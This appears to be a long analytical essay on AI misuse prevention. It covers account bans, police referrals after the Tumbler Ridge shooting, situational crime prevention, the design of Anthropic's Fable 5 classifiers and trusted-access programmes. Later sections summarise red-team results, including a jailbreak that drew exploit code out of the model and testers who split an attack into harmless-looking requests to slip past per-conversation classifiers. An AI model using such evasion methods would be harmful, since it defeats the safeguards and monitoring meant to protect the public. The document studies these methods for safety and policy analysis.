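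Targeting people with a statistical prediction worked less well in Chicago. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) studied a police list of 426 people whom a model had rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting than similar people off it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police had received little guidance on what to do with the list, so the study mainly suggests that a list achieves little without a plan for the people on it. It is only weak evidence against prediction itself.

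An AI provider can copy only part of what worked in Boston. It can warn users chosen for their recent conduct, but it can usually do no more than close their accounts, whereas the gangs knew that the police could find them and send them to prison. A student who depends on an account for coursework might take a warning seriously, but an organisation with thousands of accounts has no reason to. Focused deterrence is therefore a better argument for working with the police against organised criminals than for sending them warning emails.

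### How much harm a ban prevents

A simple formula helps to estimate what bans can achieve:

harm prevented = group's share of harm × share detected × share of their harm still to come × share not resumed after a ban

Suppose a small group of actors causes 80% of all harm, and the provider detects half of them. By the time it bans them, 40% of their harm is still to come, and half of that resumes under new accounts or on other services. The bans then prevent 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 8%, of all harm.

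That is a tenth of the 80% that made the group look like such a good target. None of the four figures is especially pessimistic, but multiplying them leaves little. The next table shows how much each improvement would add:

| Change | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Detect 75% of the group instead of 50% | 12% |
| Stop 75% of the remaining harm from resuming instead of 50% | 12% |
| Ban them with 90% of their harm still to come instead of 40% | 18% |
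| All three | 41% |

Acting sooner helps most here because the starting figure of 40% leaves the most room for improvement. But it also means acting on less evidence. A provider that waits for a third violation is more likely to be right about the user, but it lets through two more violations than a provider that acts on the first. To keep most of the benefit, a provider therefore needs to investigate quickly as well as detect misuse well.

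The formula assumes that the actors the provider detects are typical of the group. If it mostly catches the careless ones, and the careful ones do more damage, the true figure is lower. On the other hand, the formula leaves out people deterred by the prospect of a ban. It also counts only benefits, so a provider still has to weigh the result against the harm done by wrongful bans.

Actors who strike once are the hardest case. If the provider recognises them only from the attack, a ban comes too late to prevent any harm. A ban before the attack could prevent all of it, but there may be hardly anything to detect. A fraudster who has cheated 200 people has given the provider 200 chances to notice a pattern, while someone preparing a single poisoning may have asked only a few ordinary-looking questions. Waiting for a longer record does not help, because the attack may come first.

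Bans therefore work best against repeated misuse such as scams, spam and long hacking campaigns. For rare catastrophic acts, a provider has to rely mostly on safeguards that work on the first request, and investigation offers a second chance to stop someone if they leave a trace.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Sometimes a person planning a single attack does leave a trace. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, Canada. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that, according to the authorities, the attacker killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and finally herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

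Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. The company's automated systems had flagged the account, and about a dozen employees then reviewed the posts, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral to the police.

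Victims and their families allege in lawsuits that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police. Thirty complaints filed in September also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. As Bond reports, OpenAI denies that the team's head, Chris Lehane, was involved in the decision or that public relations played any part. Chief executive Sam Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

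The attacker got around the ban, as banned users often do, by opening a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it discovered the account only after her name became public. Even a perfectly enforced ban might not have prevented the shooting, because a person can carry out a shooting without a chatbot. OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reported in April that the families allege ChatGPT played a crucial role. If they are wrong, a referral was the only step on OpenAI's list that could have made much difference.

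British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call" to the federal police could have prevented the attack. That is possible, but nobody can be sure what the police would have done with a warning eight months before the attack. Outsiders also can't easily judge how clear the warning was. The province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

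OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referring cases. O'Leary wrote that a case can now qualify even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that the company would refer the June 2025 account if discovered today. Global News asked when the criteria had changed but did not get an answer. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reported that the company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban for violent activity.

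In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made an average of more than two law enforcement referrals a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations that fixate on violence. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may pause the account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A pause gives investigators time to decide whether someone is dangerous.

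Tumbler Ridge alone doesn't show that the old threshold was too high. The case is famous because it ended in a massacre, and there is no public count of similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone. Suppose there are 1,000 such accounts for every attacker. A police officer could quietly check each name for weapons and earlier incidents, and 1,000 checks would be worth doing for a good chance of preventing eight deaths. Sending armed officers to 1,000 homes, many of them the homes of teenagers who like dark fiction, would be much harder to defend. The lower threshold seems right if the police start with the quiet check, but OpenAI can't guarantee that they will.

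### Wrongful bans, profiling and surveillance

People who lose an account by mistake may lose their work with it, and they have little bargaining power. Companies say users can appeal, and Anthropic lets people on its consumer plans export their data after a ban for violating its usage policy. These measures help, but an appeal takes place after the damage has begun. More than one in ten appeals to Anthropic now succeeds, which suggests that it could catch more errors earlier. A warning or temporary pause is often a better first response than a ban when the evidence is weak and the possible harm is small.

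Profiling is a separate concern because it can affect people who have broken no rule. The RAND scale counted unemployment and juvenile convictions, which are more common among poor people and, in the United States, among Black people. A provider could similarly treat a user's country or language as a sign of danger. Companies should base bans on conduct instead, but that does not remove the problem entirely, because the ordinary conduct of a virologist or penetration tester also looks suspicious.

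OpenAI already treats some users differently based on a prediction. It estimates which users are under 18 and is restricting practical information about weapons for them, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Bot Mutiny notes that adults misclassified as minors can prove their age through an outside company. Restricting information this way is easier to justify than banning people based on a prediction, because the restriction is narrow and misclassified adults can get it lifted. Some of them will reasonably dislike handing over identity documents to do so.

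The surveillance objection applies even if a company never makes a mistake. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and monitoring means a stranger may read them. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report threats to the police, Al-Sibai, writing in Futurism, described an angry reaction. Monitoring can also reduce safety, because someone with violent thoughts who might have accepted help could stop talking about them or move to a model that nobody monitors.

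OpenAI used part of this argument after the shooting, warning that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026). It has also treated suicidal users differently from those who threaten others. According to the CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, the company did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

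Companies defend monitoring by saying that software does most of the reading and that only trained staff with restricted access see flagged conversations. These limits do more to address worries about idle curiosity than worries about governments, which can demand whatever a company has stored. OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury before disclosing user data. Government requests for this data are very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they are rising quickly. OpenAI received 309 in the second half of 2025, disclosing data in response to 209 of them, and 794 in the first half of 2026.

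Outsiders also have to take the companies' word for how well they make these decisions. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it". In *ChatGPT teen safety*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. To judge whether the new threshold is right, readers would need to know how many accounts the investigators considered, how many they referred, and how often the police found a real danger.

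## Making misuse harder for every user

Unlike bans and referrals, universal measures do not require a provider to find the right person first. Shops, police and city planners use similar methods against ordinary crime. Criminologists call these methods situational crime prevention and have studied them for about fifty years.

### Opportunities for crime

Situational crime prevention changes the settings where crimes happen rather than the character of offenders. For example, a shopkeeper can make razor blades harder to steal by moving them behind the counter, without knowing anything about the thieves. The British criminologist Ronald Clarke developed the approach from the 1970s onwards.

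The College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022) describes two theories behind the approach. One is rational choice theory, which Clarke and Derek Cornish set out in 1986. It holds that people decide whether and how to offend by weighing the reward against the risk. This weighing can be crude, as when a thief walks down a street trying car doors to find the easiest target.

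In routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, a crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. The guardian can be a security guard, a neighbour or a lock. They used the theory to explain why American burglary rose in the 1960s even though poverty was falling. More women had taken jobs, so more homes stood empty during the day, and televisions had become light enough to carry away. Burglary could therefore rise even if the number of would-be burglars stayed the same.

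Cornish and Clarke later sorted 25 techniques under five aims. Each aim has a rough equivalent among AI safeguards:

| Aim | Example from ordinary crime | Nearest AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering locks on cars | Classifiers that block harmful requests |
| Increase the risk | Security cameras | Monitoring of stored conversations |
| Reduce the rewards | Ink tags that ruin stolen clothes | Fallback to a model that gives weaker answers |
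| Reduce provocations | Separate stands for rival football fans | Ending conversations that fixate on violence |
| Remove excuses | Signs that state the rules | A notice that explains why a request failed |

*Situational crime prevention*, teaching material from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), cautions that the techniques overlap and that some do not suit every crime. Fallback, for example, also increases effort because a criminal has to do more of the work alone.

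AI safeguards most closely match the crime prevention techniques that increase the effort of offending. One of Cornish and Clarke's techniques is to control the tools of crime, for instance by restricting sales of spray paint to teenagers. AI classifiers are more like this than like a lock, because the provider controls a tool, not the victim's house, so they stop only people who need that tool.

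The other aims fit less well. A shoplifter caught on camera may be arrested, but someone who misuses a model from another country under a false name usually risks only losing the account. A provider can't reduce the ransom that a hospital will pay, even if it weakens its model's answers, and it has little influence over the grievances that make people violent. Reminding users of the rules may deter a student who thinks of himself as honest, but a ransomware gang doesn't need an excuse to break them.

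AI safeguards are also easier for attackers to test than physical ones. A burglar trying a lock has to stand at the door, where somebody may see him, but an attacker can have software try thousands of wordings on a model and then publish the one that works. A provider therefore has to keep retraining its classifiers, whereas a lock may last for decades.

### Paracetamol packs and forwarded messages

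Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, is a common painkiller that can fatally damage the liver in overdose. In September 1998 the UK limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies, which had sold much larger ones, and to 16 in other shops, which had sold packs of 24. The rule slightly inconvenienced everyone who took the drug for headaches, and anyone could still buy more at a second shop.

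Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013, *BMJ*) found that England and Wales had about 765 fewer suicides and probable suicides from paracetamol in the 11 years after the change than the earlier trend predicted, a 43% reduction. Adjusting for the general decline in suicide made little difference. An earlier study by Hawton's team also found that large overdoses became 20% less common in the second and third years after the change, as one would expect if people had fewer tablets at home.

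Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *PLoS Medicine*, also found a fall in deaths, but considered the contribution of the new pack rules unclear because deaths from some other drugs fell as well. The later study is better evidence because it covers more years and adjusts for other suicides, but neither study had a control group that kept the old packs.

The likely explanation is that many people who take an overdose decide quickly and use whatever is in the house. A smaller pack limits how much they can take during the crisis, which may pass before they get to a shop. This is evidence about impulsive acts in general, but it is weaker evidence about crime, because here the measure obstructs the same person it protects.

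The second measure slowed down rumours. In 2018, false messages about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp in India and contributed to several mob killings. At the time, users could forward a message to about 250 chats at once. In July WhatsApp began testing a limit of five chats in India and 20 elsewhere, and in January 2019 it applied the limit of five worldwide. In April 2020 it limited messages that had already been through a chain of at least five forwards to one chat at a time.

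WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company can't read them. Its limits on forwarding still work, because the app only has to count how often someone has forwarded a message. The same limits apply to dangerous rumours and harmless messages, so WhatsApp doesn't have to tell them apart, but both spread more slowly.

Groups could have up to 256 members at the time, so the limit of five cut the number of people a single forward could reach from about 64,000 to about 1,280. WhatsApp reported that total forwarding fell by 25% after the limit of five, and that highly forwarded messages fell by 70% after the stricter rule. Both figures include messages of every kind, so they don't show whether false rumours fell as much as harmless messages, or whether the limits prevented any violence.

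Anyone who wanted to reach 250 chats could still forward a message 50 times, or copy the text into a new message. De Freitas Melo and colleagues (2019) simulated the limits with data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They found that the limits could delay a message's spread considerably but could not stop highly viral content. A delay can still help if it gives fact-checkers or the police time to respond.

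### Whom friction stops

Small obstacles of this kind, often called friction, mostly stop people who were not very committed, and the same should be true of AI misuse. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of attempts to get a harmful answer, and each attempt is independent of the others. Someone who is bored or curious and gives up after five attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding, while someone prepared to make 500 attempts has about a 99% chance.

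Friction works much better against persistent attackers when each attempt also carries a risk. Suppose the provider has a 2% chance of noticing each failed attempt and closing the account. A persistent attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account then falls from 99% to 34%. If the provider notices 10% of failed attempts, the chance falls to 9%. An attacker with a supply of new accounts would do better, but each account takes time or money to obtain.

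Anthropic relies on this combination. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it wanted to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

Skill matters as well as determination. A person desperate to make a weapon may be bad at tricking classifiers, a skill that someone with no knowledge of weapons may have. Friction can stop a determined person who lacks skill with AI, at least until a more skilled person publishes a method.

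Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0, however easy it is to use.

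### The safety margin

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a company putting broad restrictions on every user of a powerful model. Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June 2026. A small group of security organisations got the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. The public version therefore had to be safe when used by people Anthropic knew almost nothing about.

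Its classifiers have a deliberately wide safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier is set to block. The reason for having one is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a provider receives a million requests related to security, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier scores each from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks. The figures here are invented:

| Score | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Harmless requests per harmful one |
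|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 2,000 | 60 | 33 |
| 60 to 79 | 8,000 | 25 | 320 |
| 40 to 59 | 30,000 | 10 | 3,000 |
| 20 to 39 | 60,000 | 4 | 15,000 |
| 0 to 19 | 900,000 | 1 | 900,000 |

Blocking every request with a score of 80 or more stops 60 of the 100 harmful requests. Lowering the threshold to 40 stops 95, and lowering it to 20 stops 99. But the step from 40 to 20 blocks another 60,000 harmless requests to stop four more harmful ones, or 15,000 for each. A provider that looked only at the overall average, about 1,000 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one, might miss this. Whether the last step is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful request compared with blocking a harmless one.

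The margin also provides some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary only slightly and let through requests just inside the blocked area. Anthropic argues that if those requests are mostly harmless, the attacker has gained very little. A jailbreak must cross the whole margin to reach the dangerous material. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any previous launch.

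### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

Anthropic's four categories of security request, from prohibited to benign, show in more detail what it wanted the classifiers to block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, phishing that installs malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, escaping from a virtual machine, security tests of payment networks | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
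| Low-risk dual use | Research on the dark web, finding flaws that other tools can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, responding to a break-in, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

The hardest line to draw is in the search for software flaws. Defenders need to find flaws in order to fix them, so Anthropic tried to block only "high-uplift" searches, meaning searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find. This rule follows from the idea of uplift, but it is hard for a classifier to apply because it has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

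The cybersecurity classifiers also don't cover cheating in video games, most cryptocurrency theft, or scams that involve no malware. Anthropic uses separate classifiers for some of these activities and considers others harmless. So a strict cybersecurity classifier gives little protection against the romance scammers who often appear in reports of banned accounts.

### Launch, suspension and return

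At launch, Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one of them flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic had also designed a safeguard for requests about developing advanced AI models, but it replaced the initial version of that safeguard with the same kind of fallback, according to a changelog in the system card, the report published with the model.

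The biology restrictions were by far the broadest. Earlier Claude models had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer confident that this was enough, partly because the model had become so capable and partly because well-resourced groups might seek its help with risky research. In one test, models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They did better than specialised protein models, despite having no specific training for the task. Such predictions help researchers design gene therapies, but they could also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

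Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months for everybody, including the programmers and accountants who never ask about viruses. It chose to release the model sooner and accept that biologists would be frustrated.

At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards. Serious misuse is almost certainly far rarer than that, so most of those sessions must have been harmless.

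Independent testers soon measured how unevenly the restrictions fell. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects their results:

| Tester or test | What happened |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, ten tests of general ability | Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, long practical tasks | Safeguards affected about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | Safeguards affected nearly 100% of questions |

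Vals AI also showed that the effect of a flag depends on what happens next. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged ones as a fallback. When Vals counted the flagged questions as failures, the score fell to 56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Users of Anthropic's own apps got the fallback automatically, so a flag could be only a mild nuisance for them. Businesses using the developer interface got a refusal unless they had switched the fallback on, and that refusal could break their software.

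Some testers complained that they could not easily tell which model had answered. Anthropic promised to inform users of each fallback, but its programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs. This is a fault in a safety measure, because people who don't know they have received a weaker answer can't decide whether to check it or look elsewhere.

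Others objected that the restrictions were too broad. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions led to a fallback, though he still thought Fable 5 was obviously the best model available. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* quoted Anthropic's admission that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

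Three days after the launch, the US government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. By the company's account, then, the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin and had given attackers nothing new.

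Anthropic nevertheless trained a new, stricter classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The classifier was ready when the controls were lifted on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned with it on 1 July.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier added very little security, because an attacker could get the same help from Haiku. One argument in its favour is that a technique that works on easy flaws might have been extended to difficult ones with more effort. But Anthropic also needed the government to lift the controls, and a provider under that kind of pressure has a strong reason to fix a publicised weakness even when the fix does more harm than good, since officials see the jailbreak but not the hours programmers lose.

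### The August update

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one that triggered about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now help users with everyday health questions, such as what a blood test result means, and help doctors with more of their clinical work. By then a newer model, Opus 5, was answering the flagged biology questions.

The classifier learns from written rules for what to block and what to allow. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecule design. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 still unusable for professional biology research or drug development.

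An 85% fall in fallbacks is a large gain for users, but it does not show how many harmful requests now get through. The provider can achieve such a fall by making the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or by blocking less.

Suppose the provider in the earlier example with invented scores raises its blocking threshold from 20 to 60. It now flags about 10,000 requests instead of 100,000, but the number of harmful requests that get through rises from one to 15. A better classifier could also flag 10,000 requests while still missing only one harmful one. Users would notice the same improvement in both cases, as would anyone who looked only at the fallback rate.

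Anthropic says that the new classifier is better at recognising subtle differences, and that the boundary has also moved to allow more. It checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure. To judge the update, outsiders would need to know what share of the same set of dangerous requests each version caught, including requests that experts had disguised as ordinary research.

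### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented it partly as a response to customers' complaints about safeguards. The biology restrictions stayed the same, but anyone could now use the model to look for flaws in source code, the text programmers write. The model still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software.

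Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. A classifier can distinguish source code from a compiled program much more easily than it can judge how difficult a flaw is to find. But this distinction doesn't perfectly separate defenders from attackers. Much of the world's software is open source, so attackers can read it too, and a hospital that wants to check a device it has bought may have only the compiled program.

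Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Opus 5. Because the model was better at hacking, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin while it worked on the classifiers. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a computer's command line, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. The two models are otherwise identical, so the gap is an unusually clean measure of how much a safeguard applied to every user lowers performance.

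For cybersecurity, unlike biology, Anthropic published evidence about both harmful and harmless requests. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example in the company's test set. Outside testers then tried to get past them. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use questions, and it got useful information on two, both dual-use.

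Trajectory Labs staff spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known flaws, but never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without mentioning the target or the goal. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable.

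That may be true of famous flaws like these, which weaker models can also describe well, but it is less reassuring about new ones. The testers showed that a patient person can get useful pieces out of a heavily guarded model by hiding what the pieces are for. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can't detect that they are being combined elsewhere, but offline monitoring has some chance of connecting the person's related requests.

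Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, kept the same basic design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology on the public model, and expanded programmes that let verified professionals apply for fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most apps send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

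Safeguards may now do little harm to other scientific work. On a test of scientific tasks done by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. It is also an average over the whole test, so the safeguards could still greatly lower performance on a few biology tasks.

### What defenders and biologists lose

People who receive a fallback still get help from a good model, so their loss is the difference between the two models. In cybersecurity this difference is large. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic reports 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 98% for Mythos 5.1.

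Those figures show both how much a criminal would gain from unrestricted access and how much an honest penetration tester loses under restrictions. The tester's loss can also lead to crime, because attackers can exploit the flaws that the tester doesn't find. Broad restrictions are therefore harder to justify in cybersecurity than the number of blocked attackers alone would suggest. They make the most sense for tasks such as writing ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders, and the least sense for fixing flaws that any model can find.

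Anthropic has found a partial way around this. All of its enterprise customers can use Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code and suggest fixes for a person to review. This gives them some of the stronger model's ability to find flaws without letting them ask it for anything they like. A criminal could still submit someone else's code, but would get suggested fixes and would need another tool to turn them into an attack.

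In biology, the benefits and the risks are both greater. Anthropic says that its protein designers worked about ten times faster on some parts of drug design with Mythos 5. In a later exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours on demanding research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, estimated that the same work would have taken the teams 15 working days without the model. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. However, no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

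The dispute over biology depends on whether a broad block would reduce the chance of a pandemic enough to justify the time researchers lose. As a rough calculation, if the block takes two hours a week from each of 10,000 researchers, they lose about a million hours a year, worth $50 million at $50 an hour. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, the block pays for itself as long as it reduces the annual chance of one by more than 1 in 20,000.

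That threshold is low, which explains why Anthropic was willing to block nearly everything at first. But wages are a poor measure of what medical research is worth. If the block caused a one-month delay in a drug that would save 1,000 lives a year, about 83 more people would die. And the reduction in risk could be well below 1 in 20,000 if the people capable of causing a pandemic would not have relied on the model. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so reasonable people will keep disagreeing about it. Both sides should still prefer a narrower classifier that catches as many dangerous requests, which is why the missing figure from August matters.

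The loss also grows over time if the fallback model stays the same. Flagged cybersecurity requests went to Opus 4.8 in June and still did in November, although Anthropic had released two stronger versions of Mythos in between. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a test of multi-stage hacking, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Each such improvement widens the gap between what the public model could do for the security teams that depend on it and what it is allowed to do, though ordinary programmers may hardly notice.

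## Giving verified users wider access

A provider can offer security teams a stronger model without offering it to everyone, as long as it can verify who they are. Trusted access does this by sorting users into groups and giving each group safeguards that suit its risk.

A request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" reads the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this as a reason to look for evidence about the person instead.

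### The arithmetic of sorting

Suppose 50,000 accounts ask for help with exploits, and 100 of them are malicious. The provider invites them all to verify themselves. Of the honest users, 45,000 pass, and the rest fail or don't try. Five malicious users also pass.

| | Honest accounts | Malicious accounts | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 49,900 | 100 | 1 in 500 |
| Verified | 45,000 | 5 | about 1 in 9,000 |
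| Not verified | 4,900 | 95 | about 1 in 53 |

Now suppose the provider also runs a monitor that flags 90% of malicious accounts and 1% of honest ones. By Bayes' rule, the same flag means very different things in the two groups:

| | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance that a flagged account is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 90 | 499 | 15% |
| Verified | 4.5 | 450 | 1% |
| Not verified | 85.5 | 49 | 64% |

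If the provider suspended every flagged account that had not verified, it would be right about two times in three. Suspending every flagged verified account would hit 100 honest users for each malicious one, so the provider should investigate those accounts before acting. This is practical, because checking all 455 or so would take about 76 hours at ten minutes each. The provider also knows who these users are, so it can ask an employer whether it authorised the work.

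The monitor would probably do worse than this on verified users, because many of them regularly write exploits for work. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them, only about one flag in 500 would be correct. For this group, a provider would do better to look for behavior that honest professionals rarely engage in, such as attacking a network that neither their employer nor a client owns.

Failing to verify is weak evidence of bad intent. In the example, 98% of the unverified users are honest. The higher share of dishonest users among them justifies keeping the ordinary safeguards on them, but not banning them.

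Sorting users also doesn't reduce misuse by itself. Suppose a malicious user does one unit of harm with the restricted model and 20 with the unrestricted one. The 100 malicious users would then do 100 units of harm if everybody were restricted and 2,000 if nobody were. With trusted access, the 95 who failed the check do 95 units and the five who passed do 100, for a total of 195. That is nearly twice the harm of restricting everybody, even though the check kept out 95% of the malicious users. The programme is worthwhile only if the 45,000 honest users prevent more than the additional 95 units of harm with the unrestricted model, or produce other benefits worth as much. In cybersecurity they plausibly do, because one defender who fixes a flaw in popular software protects everyone who uses it.

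### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a pilot based on users' identity. Even trusted users could not use its models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. In April the company restricted a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying that OpenAI imposed this restriction after "dissing" Anthropic for limiting access to Mythos.

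In August OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply if they are at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key. Organisations apply by describing their security work and how they plan to use the models. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and exploit development. It accepts only organisations, with a few exceptions, and has stricter checks.

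The two tiers differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary users | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
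| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removed the classifiers around the model but left the model's refusal training in place. In one example, a user asked for a Mac program that gets past the system's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, supplied it. Blue can still help with the more routine defensive work it is meant for, but a penetration tester would gain little from it.

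Verified individuals also get less help from the newest models. According to OpenAI, Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra, which require Red. The most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval on top of Red. OpenAI continues to monitor approved users, who cannot pass their access on to customers.

OpenAI's programme for biologists, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is much narrower. It is limited to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and what they want to do. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block help with weapons, and OpenAI monitors closely for abuse.

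### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic began in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, to the members of Project Glasswing, who were securing critical software. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reports roughly 50 partners in April and 150 in June.

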